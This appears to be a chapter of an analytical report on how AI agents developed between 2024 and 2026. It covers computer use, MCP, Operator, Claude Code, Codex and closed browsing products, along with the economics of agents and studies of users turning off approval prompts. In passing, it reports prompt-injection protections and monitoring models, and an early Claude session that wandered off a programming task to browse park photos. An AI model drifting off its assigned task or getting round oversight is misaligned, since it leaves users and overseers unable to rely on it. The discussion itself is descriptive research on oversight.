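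Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that developers had previously built special tools to suit the model, but computer use required training the model to use tools made for people. The company trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. Anthropic included computer use in an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost the same as the previous version. Developers who only wanted a better model for programming therefore got one that could also use a computer if they connected it to one.

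Claude was much worse than people at using a computer. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, it completed 14.9%, or 22.0% when it could take more steps, while people usually complete 70% to 75%. The next-best system completed 7.8%. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session, it interrupted a programming task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

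Anthropic had a commercial reason to release the feature anyway. A lot of modern work happens on computers, and a model that can use any program could take on jobs that no existing assistant could do. Six companies, including Asana and DoorDash, were already trying it on tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps. Anthropic also had a safety reason for releasing it early. It judged that the upgraded model needed only its existing safeguards, and it preferred to deal with the problems of computer use at that point rather than introduce the ability later in a much more dangerous model. This is a reasonable argument for iterative deployment, provided developers learn the lessons before they build the dangerous models. The drawback is that customers who build products on computer use will expect the next model to have it too.

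The limits at launch were mostly advice. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, pointed out that the developer had to provide the computer, whereas OpenAI ran Code Interpreter on its own machines. The developer's software also ran the three tools described in Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, which were for the screen, text editing and the command line, so the developer decided which files and accounts Claude could reach. Anthropic recommended low-risk tasks, added software to detect misuse, and, with US elections two weeks away, steered Claude away from posting on social media or using government websites.

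By 2026 developers no longer needed a beta setting for computer use. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes an extra protection that looks for prompt injection and makes the model ask the user before following a suspicious instruction. Customers whose products have no human in the loop can ask Anthropic to turn it off.

### One connection for many applications

In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic said in its announcement that even the best models were cut off from the data they needed, and that developers had to write a custom connection for every new source.

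MCP divides the work between servers and clients. A server is a program that offers tools, usually for one service such as Google Drive or Slack. A client is the part of an AI application that connects to servers. An electricity supplier could use MCP like this:

1. The supplier writes a server with two tools. One returns current tariffs, and the other submits an application to switch.
2. A customer adds the server to an AI application. The application's client connects to it and requests a list of its tools.
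3. The server returns the name, purpose and inputs of each tool.
4. The application gives this list to the model along with the customer's request, and the model writes a tool call when it needs one.
5. The client passes the call to the server, which runs it and returns the result for the model to read.

A model calls tools through MCP the same way it does in ordinary function calling, so a model that can call tools can use any MCP server through a compatible application, even without MCP-specific training.

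A standard saves work because it changes how the number of connections grows. Suppose there are M applications and N services. If every application needs its own link to every service, developers have to write

M × N

links. With a standard, each application needs one client and each service needs one server, which makes about

M + N

pieces of software. For 10 applications and 50 services, that is 60 instead of 500. A new service needs one server instead of 10 links, and a new application gets all 50 services by adding one client. The saving is (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1, so a standard is pointless for a single application and becomes more valuable as both numbers grow.

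The formula overstates the saving, because applications support MCP to different degrees and no one would have written all 500 links. A small supplier would probably have written one for ChatGPT, or none. More importantly, that supplier now has a reason to write a server, since one piece of software can reach the customers of all 10 applications.

Companies can also add tools to a model without any further decision by its maker. The supplier publishes a server and the customer connects it, and the company that trained the model may never hear of either step. The supplier might start with a server that only returns tariffs and add the switching tool a month later. The new tool would then appear the next time the client requested the list. By contrast, OpenAI could decide which plugins to admit to its 2023 store.

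The maker can refuse to support MCP in its own products, restrict it to certain customers or offer a list of approved servers. Anthropic's directory of approved connectors had over 75 entries by December 2025. There were then more than 10,000 active public servers, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), so the directory covered less than 1% of them. Anthropic also let users connect servers they chose themselves to its desktop application. It has much less control over applications that other companies build on its models.

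Anthropic mostly presented MCP as a way to get "better, more relevant responses", which is closer to Branwen's argument about intelligence than to his argument about labor. Most of the servers it supplied at launch gave access to stored information, such as files, code and databases. But the connections were two-way, and one server was for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. Block, a payments company that adopted MCP early, planned to use it for agents that would take over mechanical work. Anthropic also recommended Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing new servers quickly, so a developer could have the model write the software that connected it to more tools.

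### Why rivals adopted Anthropic's standard

OpenAI adopted MCP on March 26, 2025, four months after Anthropic published it. "People love MCP," Altman wrote in a post quoted in Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026*. OpenAI first added support to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In an announcement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said it was also working on support in its API and the ChatGPT desktop application. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) describes the move as notable because Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded startup rival.

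Microsoft announced its support for MCP the same week, along with a server for operating web browsers, according to VentureBeat's *The open source Model Context Protocol was just updated*. By December, the products that had adopted MCP included ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to Anthropic.

OpenAI had to build only one client to support MCP, and its customers could then use every server that developers had already written for Claude. Without MCP, OpenAI's products would have had fewer tools. Each new adopter made servers more worthwhile to write, which gave the remaining companies more reason to join. A company that wanted to hold back for safety reasons would have had to give up the whole collection, including the harmless tools, or take the time to sort the safe servers from the dangerous ones.

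On December 9, 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded it, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Its two other founding projects are goose, an agent from Block, and AGENTS.md, from OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic wanted to keep the standard neutral and open, and left the people who maintained it in charge. The move also means that no single AI company can withdraw MCP. If Anthropic came to regret MCP, it could remove the client from its own products, but the servers and everyone else's clients would keep working.

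Anthropic also reported 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. That figure is a poor measure of how many people used MCP, because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly. The 10,000 servers are better evidence that many developers thought it worth offering tools to AI models, though they don't show how often models called those tools.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025, three months after Anthropic released computer use. Operator was an agent that used its own web browser to fill in forms, order groceries or book tickets. OpenAI said in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that the agent would save people time on everyday tasks and open up "new engagement opportunities for businesses", some of which wanted more of their visitors to buy. OpenAI worked with companies including DoorDash, Uber, Priceline, Instacart and OpenTable,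 the last two of which had supplied plugins in 2023.

OpenAI must have started work on Operator before it saw Anthropic's product, which came out only three months earlier. Operator ran on a newly trained model called Computer-Using Agent, which combined GPT-4o's vision with further reinforcement learning. Several companies had been working toward the same thing. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) noted that Google and Microsoft had also announced agents in late 2024.

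The new model completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, against 22.0% for the previous best. Its lead was smaller on websites. It scored 58.1% on WebArena, where an agent built specifically for browsing had already reached 57.1%, and matched the best browsing agent on a second test, at 87%. But because it used the screen, the same model could work almost anywhere.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) lists small trials that give a better idea of what customers got. Operator made a Spotify playlist correctly in 10 of 10 attempts but found a suitable house in Seattle in only 3 of 10. When asked to look for a concert hall in London, it succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts if the prompt gave the exact hours and suggested where on the site to look, and in 3 of 10 without those hints. A user who knows the site well enough to give such hints could often do the search themselves.

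OpenAI surrounded Operator with more restrictions than Anthropic had put on computer use. It could do this because the browser ran on its own machines:

- Only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro could use it, and *Computer Use Gains Momentum* gives the price of that plan as $200 a month.
- The user had to take over the browser to enter passwords or payment details.
- Operator was trained to request approval before it placed an order or sent an email.
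- On email and financial sites it worked only while the user was watching.
- It refused some tasks altogether, such as bank transactions and decisions on job applications, and it could not open many gambling, adult, drug and gun sites.
- A second model watched for suspicious content and could pause the work.

OpenAI's 2023 browser could not submit forms, for security reasons. Less than two years later, submitting forms was the main purpose of Operator, and OpenAI relied on confirmations and monitoring to manage the risk. An electricity customer could have asked Operator to find a tariff and fill in the application, then approved it before Operator submitted it. A customer who only approves the last step is at level 4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, although they put Operator itself at level 2, where user and agent can hand work back and forth.

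### ChatGPT agent and the AI browsers

OpenAI had said it would bring Operator into ChatGPT once it was confident about safety and usability, and it did so less than six months later, on July 17, 2025. ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with deep research, a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. OpenAI had noticed that many people were giving Operator jobs better suited to deep research. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes another newly trained model, from the same family as o3, with access to a command line and to connected accounts such as Google Drive.

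ChatGPT agent went to many more people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), Pro subscribers got 400 messages a month, and those on the cheaper Plus and Team plans got 40. People in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. ChatGPT agent kept most of Operator's safeguards, including confirmation before purchases, supervision while it sent emails and a refusal to make bank transfers. It could read a connected calendar or inbox, but the user had to log in through the browser before it could change anything there. But it could run on a schedule, and its command line had limited internet access, which Code Interpreter had lacked in 2023.

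OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's overall risk was higher than Operator's because it had more tools and more users. As a precaution, the company treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry. It also said it expected to "adjust the amount of oversight required from the user" to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

Google's browsing agent, Project Mariner, similarly looked at screenshots of web pages in Chrome, then clicked, typed and filled in forms. Google let a small group try it in December 2024, when the company released Gemini 2.0, and offered it more widely after its I/O conference in May 2025.

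Other products put the agent inside the user's own browser, which can make it more powerful because the user is already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released a browser called Comet in July 2025. In August, Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers. OpenAI released its browser, Atlas, on October 21, explaining in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that a browser is where all of a person's "work, tools, and context come together". Atlas came out first for Mac, and users could import saved passwords from their old browser. Everyone could use it for ordinary browsing and chat, but OpenAI limited agent mode to a preview for paying subscribers.

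### Claude Code and Codex

The most successful agents in this period worked on programs and files. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, on the same day as a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer, where it can read a project, edit files and run commands, and at first it needed permission for most changes. OpenAI followed in May with Codex, whose model, codex-1, was a version of o3 with further training in software engineering. Codex worked in a sandbox on OpenAI's machines, and at launch it had no internet access during a task.

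Programming suits agents because the model can work by reading and writing text, so it doesn't have to work out where a button is. The work is also easy to test, and the programmer can go back to an earlier version if something breaks. A model with access to a command line can also process spreadsheets, download files and operate other programs, which makes a programming agent useful for a lot of work that isn't programming.

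In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, a general office agent that uses Codex technology. By then, more than 5 million people used Codex every week, over a million of them for work other than software development. These are OpenAI's own counts, and The Next Web (2026) cautioned that they measure weekly users, not paying customers or agents run.

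### The browsing agents that closed

OpenAI closed Operator as a separate product after about half a year and moved its abilities into ChatGPT, where many more subscribers could use them.

ChatGPT agent peaked around its launch at 4 million paying users a week, about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying users, but had fewer than 1 million within a few months, The Information reported. The figures come from one unnamed person with knowledge of the product, who said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which relies on the same report, adds that some subscribers didn't know the agent existed, and that it had problems with speed, reliability and security. The name probably added to the confusion, because ChatGPT could already search the web and run code without agent mode.

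OpenAI had reportedly hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. With 680 million weekly users, that would have been 68 million people, nearly twice the number who paid for ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't have met that goal without opening the agent to free users, so missing it is little evidence of weak demand. The fall from 4 million weekly users to under 1 million is stronger evidence, because those people had access and had tried the agent. The limit of 40 messages a month may have kept some Plus subscribers from using the agent regularly, but it doesn't explain why so many people stopped using it even once a week.

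After that, OpenAI turned for a time to narrower agents such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. Users understood what these were for, according to The Decoder, and a product with fewer functions was easier to make reliable. Drexler expected people to want bounded services like these. But about six months later OpenAI returned to a general agent with ChatGPT Work, which can keep working for hours across a person's applications.

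OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one subscriber complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but, unlike agent mode, couldn't let the user take over the browser to log in. OpenAI has since described support for logins in its desktop application, so the loss looks more like a gap between two products than a decision to give agents less access.

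Google also closed its agent, Project Mariner, on May 4, 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026). In March the company had moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects, The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* reported. Google kept the technology and put many of its features into the Gemini API and other products, according to Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026). Comet had reached only 2.8 million users by then, according to Shopifreaks' *Google disbands its Project Mariner browser agent team* (2026), which says the shift happened because programming agents, which work through text commands, are faster and more reliable.

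Atlas lasted less than ten months. OpenAI was still improving Atlas's agent mode in February 2026, when its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes advertised less "laziness" on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. By July the company had decided to close Atlas. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it set August 9 as the last day and promised a more capable browser inside ChatGPT, with downloads and multiple tabs.

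Four browsing products closed, and in each case the company moved the abilities into another product. Customers had little interest in a separate agent for clicking through websites, at least when it was slow and often failed. This is evidence that people won't accept just any agent they are offered. It is little evidence of demand for tools that only advise, because the companies put their effort into agents that could do more.

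### How many of these models were new?

The table continues the one for 2023 to mid-2024.

| Date | What was added | Model beneath | Newly trained for it? | Safeguards at launch | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Computer use, for developers | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the same day | Yes | Public beta; advice to choose low-risk tasks; software to detect misuse | Available without a beta setting by 2026 |
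| November 2024 | MCP | Any model that can call tools | No | Local servers only in Claude's desktop application; other applications set their own rules | OpenAI and Microsoft adopted it in March 2025; run by a foundation since December 2025 |
| December 2024 | Project Mariner | Gemini 2.0, released the same month | Unclear | Small group of testers; confirmation before purchases | Wider release from May 2025; closed May 4, 2026; features moved to other Gemini products |
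| January 23, 2025 | Operator | Computer-Using Agent, based partly on GPT-4o | Yes | US Pro subscribers; confirmations; supervised sites; blocked sites | Became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same day | Unclear | Research preview; permission prompts | Still on sale |
| May 2025 | Codex | codex-1, a version of o3 | Yes | Some paid plans; sandbox without internet access | Part of the ChatGPT desktop application since July 2026 |
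| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | New model in the o3 family | Yes | Paid plans with monthly limits; confirmations; supervised tasks | Closed; ChatGPT Work took its place |
| October 21, 2025 | Atlas, with agent mode | Not named | Unclear | Agent mode in preview for paying subscribers | Closing date of August 9, 2026; features moved to ChatGPT |

Companies trained a model specifically for five of the 14 additions in the two tables: function calling, computer use, Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent. Three others worked with existing models or apparently did: Auto-GPT, custom GPTs and MCP. It is unclear from the public record whether companies trained models specifically for the other six. By this count, companies turned finished chat models into agents in some cases, but they trained the model further for most of the products that could act on websites or write software by themselves.

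None of the five was built from scratch, though. Codex-1 was a version of o3, and the Computer-Using Agent drew on GPT-4o. Anthropic taught Claude to use a screen by training it on a few simple programs. The companies haven't published how much computation this extra training took, so outsiders can't check Barak's estimate that nearly all the computation goes into the underlying predictor. But his broader point holds up fairly well: a company that already has a strong general model can turn it into an agent without repeating most of the work.

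The result also depends on whether one counts tools or major products. MCP is one row in the table, but it represents more than 10,000 servers, each of which can add tools to models already on sale. Far more tools have come from additions to unchanged models than from new training, but new training accounts for more of the major products.

The two also work together, because a model trained once can use many tools. After Anthropic had trained Claude to use a screen, customers could point it at a new website without retraining it. Companies have since made computer use an ordinary skill of their general models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* list it beside writing among the things that GPT-6.1 Terra can do. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists general models such as GPT-5.1 as available for that product, which launched with a special model. A customer who buys such a general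 model for writing also gets one that can operate a computer once it is connected.

Branwen predicted that economic pressure would favor agents, and whether the models were new matters little to his argument. A company that trains a model to click buttons has invested more in agents than one that attaches a search engine to a finished model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made some version of this investment within a few months of each other, when the best systems still failed at most computer tasks and customers had not yet shown that they would pay for agents.

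## Does agency pay?

Customers now pay AI companies a great deal, but this spending shows only that the sellers gained and that the buyers expected to. A broker might buy an AI agent because its competitors did, and save nothing. Two brokers might both profit from agents by winning households' business from a third, without making the economy any richer. Agency can therefore be more profitable for sellers than for buyers, and the economy's gain can be larger or smaller than the buyers'.

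### What sellers earn

Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts, because it filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company had expected $15.2 billion for the whole of 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025).

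It is harder to tell how much of the money comes from agents. Customers who pay by use brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscribers $789 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which relied on a copy of the confidential filing. These figures group customers by how they pay, not by whether they use agents. A company may pay by use to have Claude sort its mail, which isn't using an agent, and a programmer on a monthly plan may run Claude Code all day.

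Claude Code's revenue is a better guide. In December 2025, Anthropic said the product was earning at a rate of over $1 billion a year, the Russian site vc.ru (2025) reported. PitchBook (2026) later put the rate at $2.5 billion. At that rate, Claude Code would earn more in a year than all of Anthropic's subscriptions earned in 2025, although the two figures overlap. It would still be only about 8% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in the first half of 2026. The true share for agents is probably much higher, since other companies build agents on Claude and pay for them as ordinary use. For Codex, OpenAI has announced the number of weekly users, which is a poor measure of revenue.

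Selling access to a finished model is very profitable. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, which left it about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). After partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents. The company still had an operating loss of $693 million, mainly because of research and training. A new tool that gets customers to use a released model more therefore brings in high-margin revenue without the expense of developing another model.

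Anthropic also needs that use to grow. It has signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of computing capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. A person can read only a limited number of answers in a day, so to sell that much computing, Anthropic probably needs software that keeps working while the customer does something else.

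Anthropic also has a use for agents in its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. If he is right, Anthropic would have a reason to build more autonomous systems even if outside demand were weak.

### Paying by the token or by the month

Sellers measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. On a metered plan, the seller's profit from a job, before its fixed costs, is

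tokens used × (price per token − cost per token)

The value of the job to the customer appears nowhere in this formula.

Agents use many tokens because the scaffold sends the conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds k tokens and the scaffold always resends everything, a job with n steps makes the model process

k × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 1,000 new tokens per step, a job of 10 steps comes to 55,000 tokens and a job of 100 steps to about 5 million. Ten times the steps means about 92 times the tokens. Actual bills rise less steeply, because sellers usually charge less for text that the model has already processed and scaffolds shorten long conversations. But an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes the same basic effect: customers deploy more agents on more steps, tokens per task go up, and the money goes to Anthropic.

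Suppose the electricity broker pays $5 per million tokens, and its agent normally needs 400,000 tokens to switch a household, so each switch costs $2. If the agent gets lost on a supplier's website and uses 1.2 million tokens, the broker pays $6 for the same switch and the seller earns three times as much.

Sellers still have reasons to avoid waste. A broker that tracks its cost per switch can move to a cheaper rival. In September, Anthropic advertised that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5. The company also says that demand exceeds its computing capacity, so when one customer's agent wastes tokens, the company loses the chance to sell them to another. Sellers' remaining incentive is to get customers to hand over longer jobs. A seller that charges by usage earns more when a customer moves from asking questions to assigning tasks, and more again when the agent can continue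 without waiting for the customer.

Longer runs can be good for customers too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude took about five actions per prompt when the user seemed to be a novice at the task. For experts, it took 12 actions and produced five times as much text as it did for novices. There was clear evidence of success, such as passed tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and 28% to 33% of sessions by users of intermediate skill or better. So the people who get the most from the product also tend to generate the most use per prompt. These results depend on Claude's ratings of the users' skill and success, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

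A flat subscription has nearly the opposite effect. A seller that charges $20 a month keeps $16 if a customer's questions cost $4 to answer, but loses $50 if the customer runs agents that cost $70. The seller wants an impressive agent to attract subscribers but doesn't want them to use it heavily, so it sets limits or offers a more expensive plan. OpenAI, for example, capped ChatGPT agent at 40 messages a month on its cheaper plans. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, quietly put limits on its flat Pro plan in 2025. vc.ru reported that some developers left for competitors, that one complained of using up a subscription in three days, and that the company apologized and promised refunds.

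The broker could also pay by result, say $4 for each completed switch. The seller would then bear the cost when its agent got lost. But Anthropic expects "the substantial majority" of its revenue for the foreseeable future to come from payment by use, which rewards long runs.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they become part of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

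The average number of pull requests per active developer per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this increase was due to AI. To isolate AI's effect, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer goes from 20 pull requests to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.1, or about 1.36.

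Their preferred model, slightly simplified, is

log(pull requests) = developer + month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The "developer" term accounts for lasting differences between people, and the "month" term for whatever affected everyone at once. At the levels of use in April 2026, starting to use AI adds 0.11 and accumulated use adds about 0.27. The total is 0.38, which corresponds to an estimated 46% increase in output from AI (e^0.38 = 1.46). The other estimates of the average effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42%, and one isn't statistically significant. Heavier use may also partly result from high output, since developers who produce more code accumulate more AI-written lines.

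The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and the share of pull requests that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers did much of the remaining review. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, although that measure would miss many defects.

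Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly Claude Code spending per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The AI cost of each pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

The company may still have got good value. If a developer costs a hypothetical $12,000 a month, $856 is about 7% of that cost. Leaving aside the extra reviewing, the agent pays for itself if it adds more than 7% to the value of the developer's work. A buyer can therefore gain from a modest improvement, and can keep spending even if each additional dollar buys less than the last.

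He and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about AI use in general than about autonomy. They count a developer as an AI user from the first recorded use of Cursor or Claude Code, and the records don't show which model did the work. Over the same period, most developers moved from Cursor to Claude Code, gained practice, and got access to three new models. Any of these could have produced the gain. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable, with no limits on AI budgets and a lot of new code. In its older code, the effect was about 12% and not statistically significant.

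### More code, but not much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, come closer to separating autonomy from other uses of AI. Using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub, they matched users of AI tools with similar developers and compared three generations of tools. They measured activity by commits, which are saved changes to a program. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

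| Generation of tool | Cumulative rise in commits | Rise over the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines | 40% | 40% |
| Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer | 140% | 71% |
| Autonomous agents, which work on their own | 180% | 17% |

Interactive agents brought the largest increase in commits. Letting agents work alone added 17% on top of that, and better models may explain part of this further gain. This fits Drexler's expectation that people can get most of the benefit while they stay involved. But commits don't measure the time a developer saves, for example when an autonomous agent makes the same changes while the developer is in a meeting.

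Most of the extra code that developers produced with AI never reached users. Developers who used AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, though LeadDev puts the rise in releases at 20%. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that if AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to people, the ratio of AI to human effort rises by only 0.25%. The two are complements, so it is hard to make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. The usual formula for output with this elasticity, if one gives AI effort A and human effort H equal weight, is

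output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose A and H both start at 1, so output is 1. If A rises to 2.8, matching a 180% increase in coding activity, output rises to only 1.24. However large A gets, output can't exceed 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but they give a result close to the measured rise in releases.

Branwen could take this as support for his argument from Amdahl's law, since the people who review and release the code slow down the whole process. Removing them would help only if AI can do their part well enough. Releasing apps without human approval also wouldn't make people want them, and the apps would still compete for potential users' limited time.

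### RAND's two worlds

Evidence from individual buyers leaves out what might happen if agents could do nearly any job. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World it can replace them completely, and the number of agents can grow with the supply of computing power. Sytsma, who cites Branwen as a proponent of agents, aims to estimate how much growth a society would give up by having only tools.

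In both worlds, output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and labor. In Tool World, only the human workforce L counts as labor:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

In Agent World, N agents join the workforce, each of them ω times as productive as a person:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

If 50 agents, each doing the work of two people, join 100 workers, labor doubles from 100 to 200 and output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 1.57, with the same capital and technology. Agents also work as researchers, so they raise technology (A) over time. In Tool World, AI only makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive.

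Nobody knows the right values for many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different ones.

| Economy | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without added AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 0.97 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, or 2.6 at the median. The mean is higher because output grew explosively in a few simulations. Tool World did slightly better in about 2% of all simulations.

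Sytsma acknowledges that an advantage for Agent World is unsurprising, because human population growth limits Tool World by construction. The size of the advantage depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can run. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and calls the range highly speculative. The size of the advantage also depends heavily on the share of output that society invests in computing.

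A more basic assumption is that agents can substitute perfectly for people. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 is far from that, at least for programming with the AI they studied. Sytsma concedes that if people and AI are complements, growth in Agent World would probably be much lower, because the size of the human workforce would also limit it.

The model also understates the benefits of tools. In Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers find new ideas, so an assistant that lets a broker's employee serve twice as many households adds nothing to output directly. The 3.8 points therefore probably overstate how much growth a society would lose by keeping people in charge of the work, even if agents became as capable as Sytsma supposes.

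Sytsma also assumes that Agent World is safe and that workers who lose their jobs find other productive things to do. Even then, Tool World would be worth choosing if its safety and other benefits equalled between 1.2 and 2.8 years of economic output, depending on society's attitude to risk.

RAND's estimate has little to do with the pressure on any one seller. The largest gains appear only in simulations where agents make up over 90% of researchers, and they are spread across the whole economy, so a single company can't capture them. A company deciding whether to connect its model to a bank account only needs to know what customers will pay for it.

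### Can sellers profit if buyers don't?

A seller can add tools to a model because it expects more revenue, which depends on what buyers think they will gain, without waiting for studies like He and colleagues'. The commercial pressure toward agents can therefore be strong while the measured gains to buyers are modest. Branwen suggests on economic grounds that agents spread because they serve their users better, but the expectation of better service can also be enough, at least for a time.

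Buyers who gain nothing should eventually stop paying. ChatGPT's users abandoned plugins, and most soon stopped using ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's business customers, however, have so far increased their spending. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), this means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900, after accounting for those who cut back or left. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900.

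This is good evidence that buyers believe they are gaining, but weaker evidence that they are. Many of them were probably still trying Claude out a year earlier, so their spending would jump when they put it into general use. Some managers have also made AI use compulsory. Shopify told its employees to regard it as "a fundamental expectation", and Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt the tools, as He and colleagues note. In such companies, spending can rise for a while whatever the results. An agent also costs little compared with the person who uses it, so a small real gain would be enough to keep most customers.

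There are some signs that the spending could fall. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on stronger competition from OpenAI and others and on a run of less popular Claude models. If that is right, some customers may have changed suppliers without giving up on agents. But *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Anthropic can't cancel many of its own contracts for computing power.

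If disappointed buyers started to leave, sellers wouldn't necessarily go back to tools that only advise. They would have to make agents more valuable to the remaining buyers, and judging by Demirer and colleagues' results, an obvious way to do that would be to reduce the time people spend checking the agents' work.

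## Do users and developers relax human approval?

Users can cut the time they spend checking an agent without waiting for the seller to do it. Claude Code lets them turn off permission prompts, and Anthropic can see how many do. Anthropic published its findings in a February 2026 study, where it also argued that good oversight doesn't require approving every action.

The study used two data sources. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see when a user approved, interrupted or waited. For products that other companies build on Claude, they took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had to examine each one in isolation, because Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same job. Claude classified the data from both sources because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

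### From approving to interrupting

People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. An electricity customer who moved from approving each action to watching the agent might confirm every form at first, and later step in only when the agent starts comparing business tariffs.

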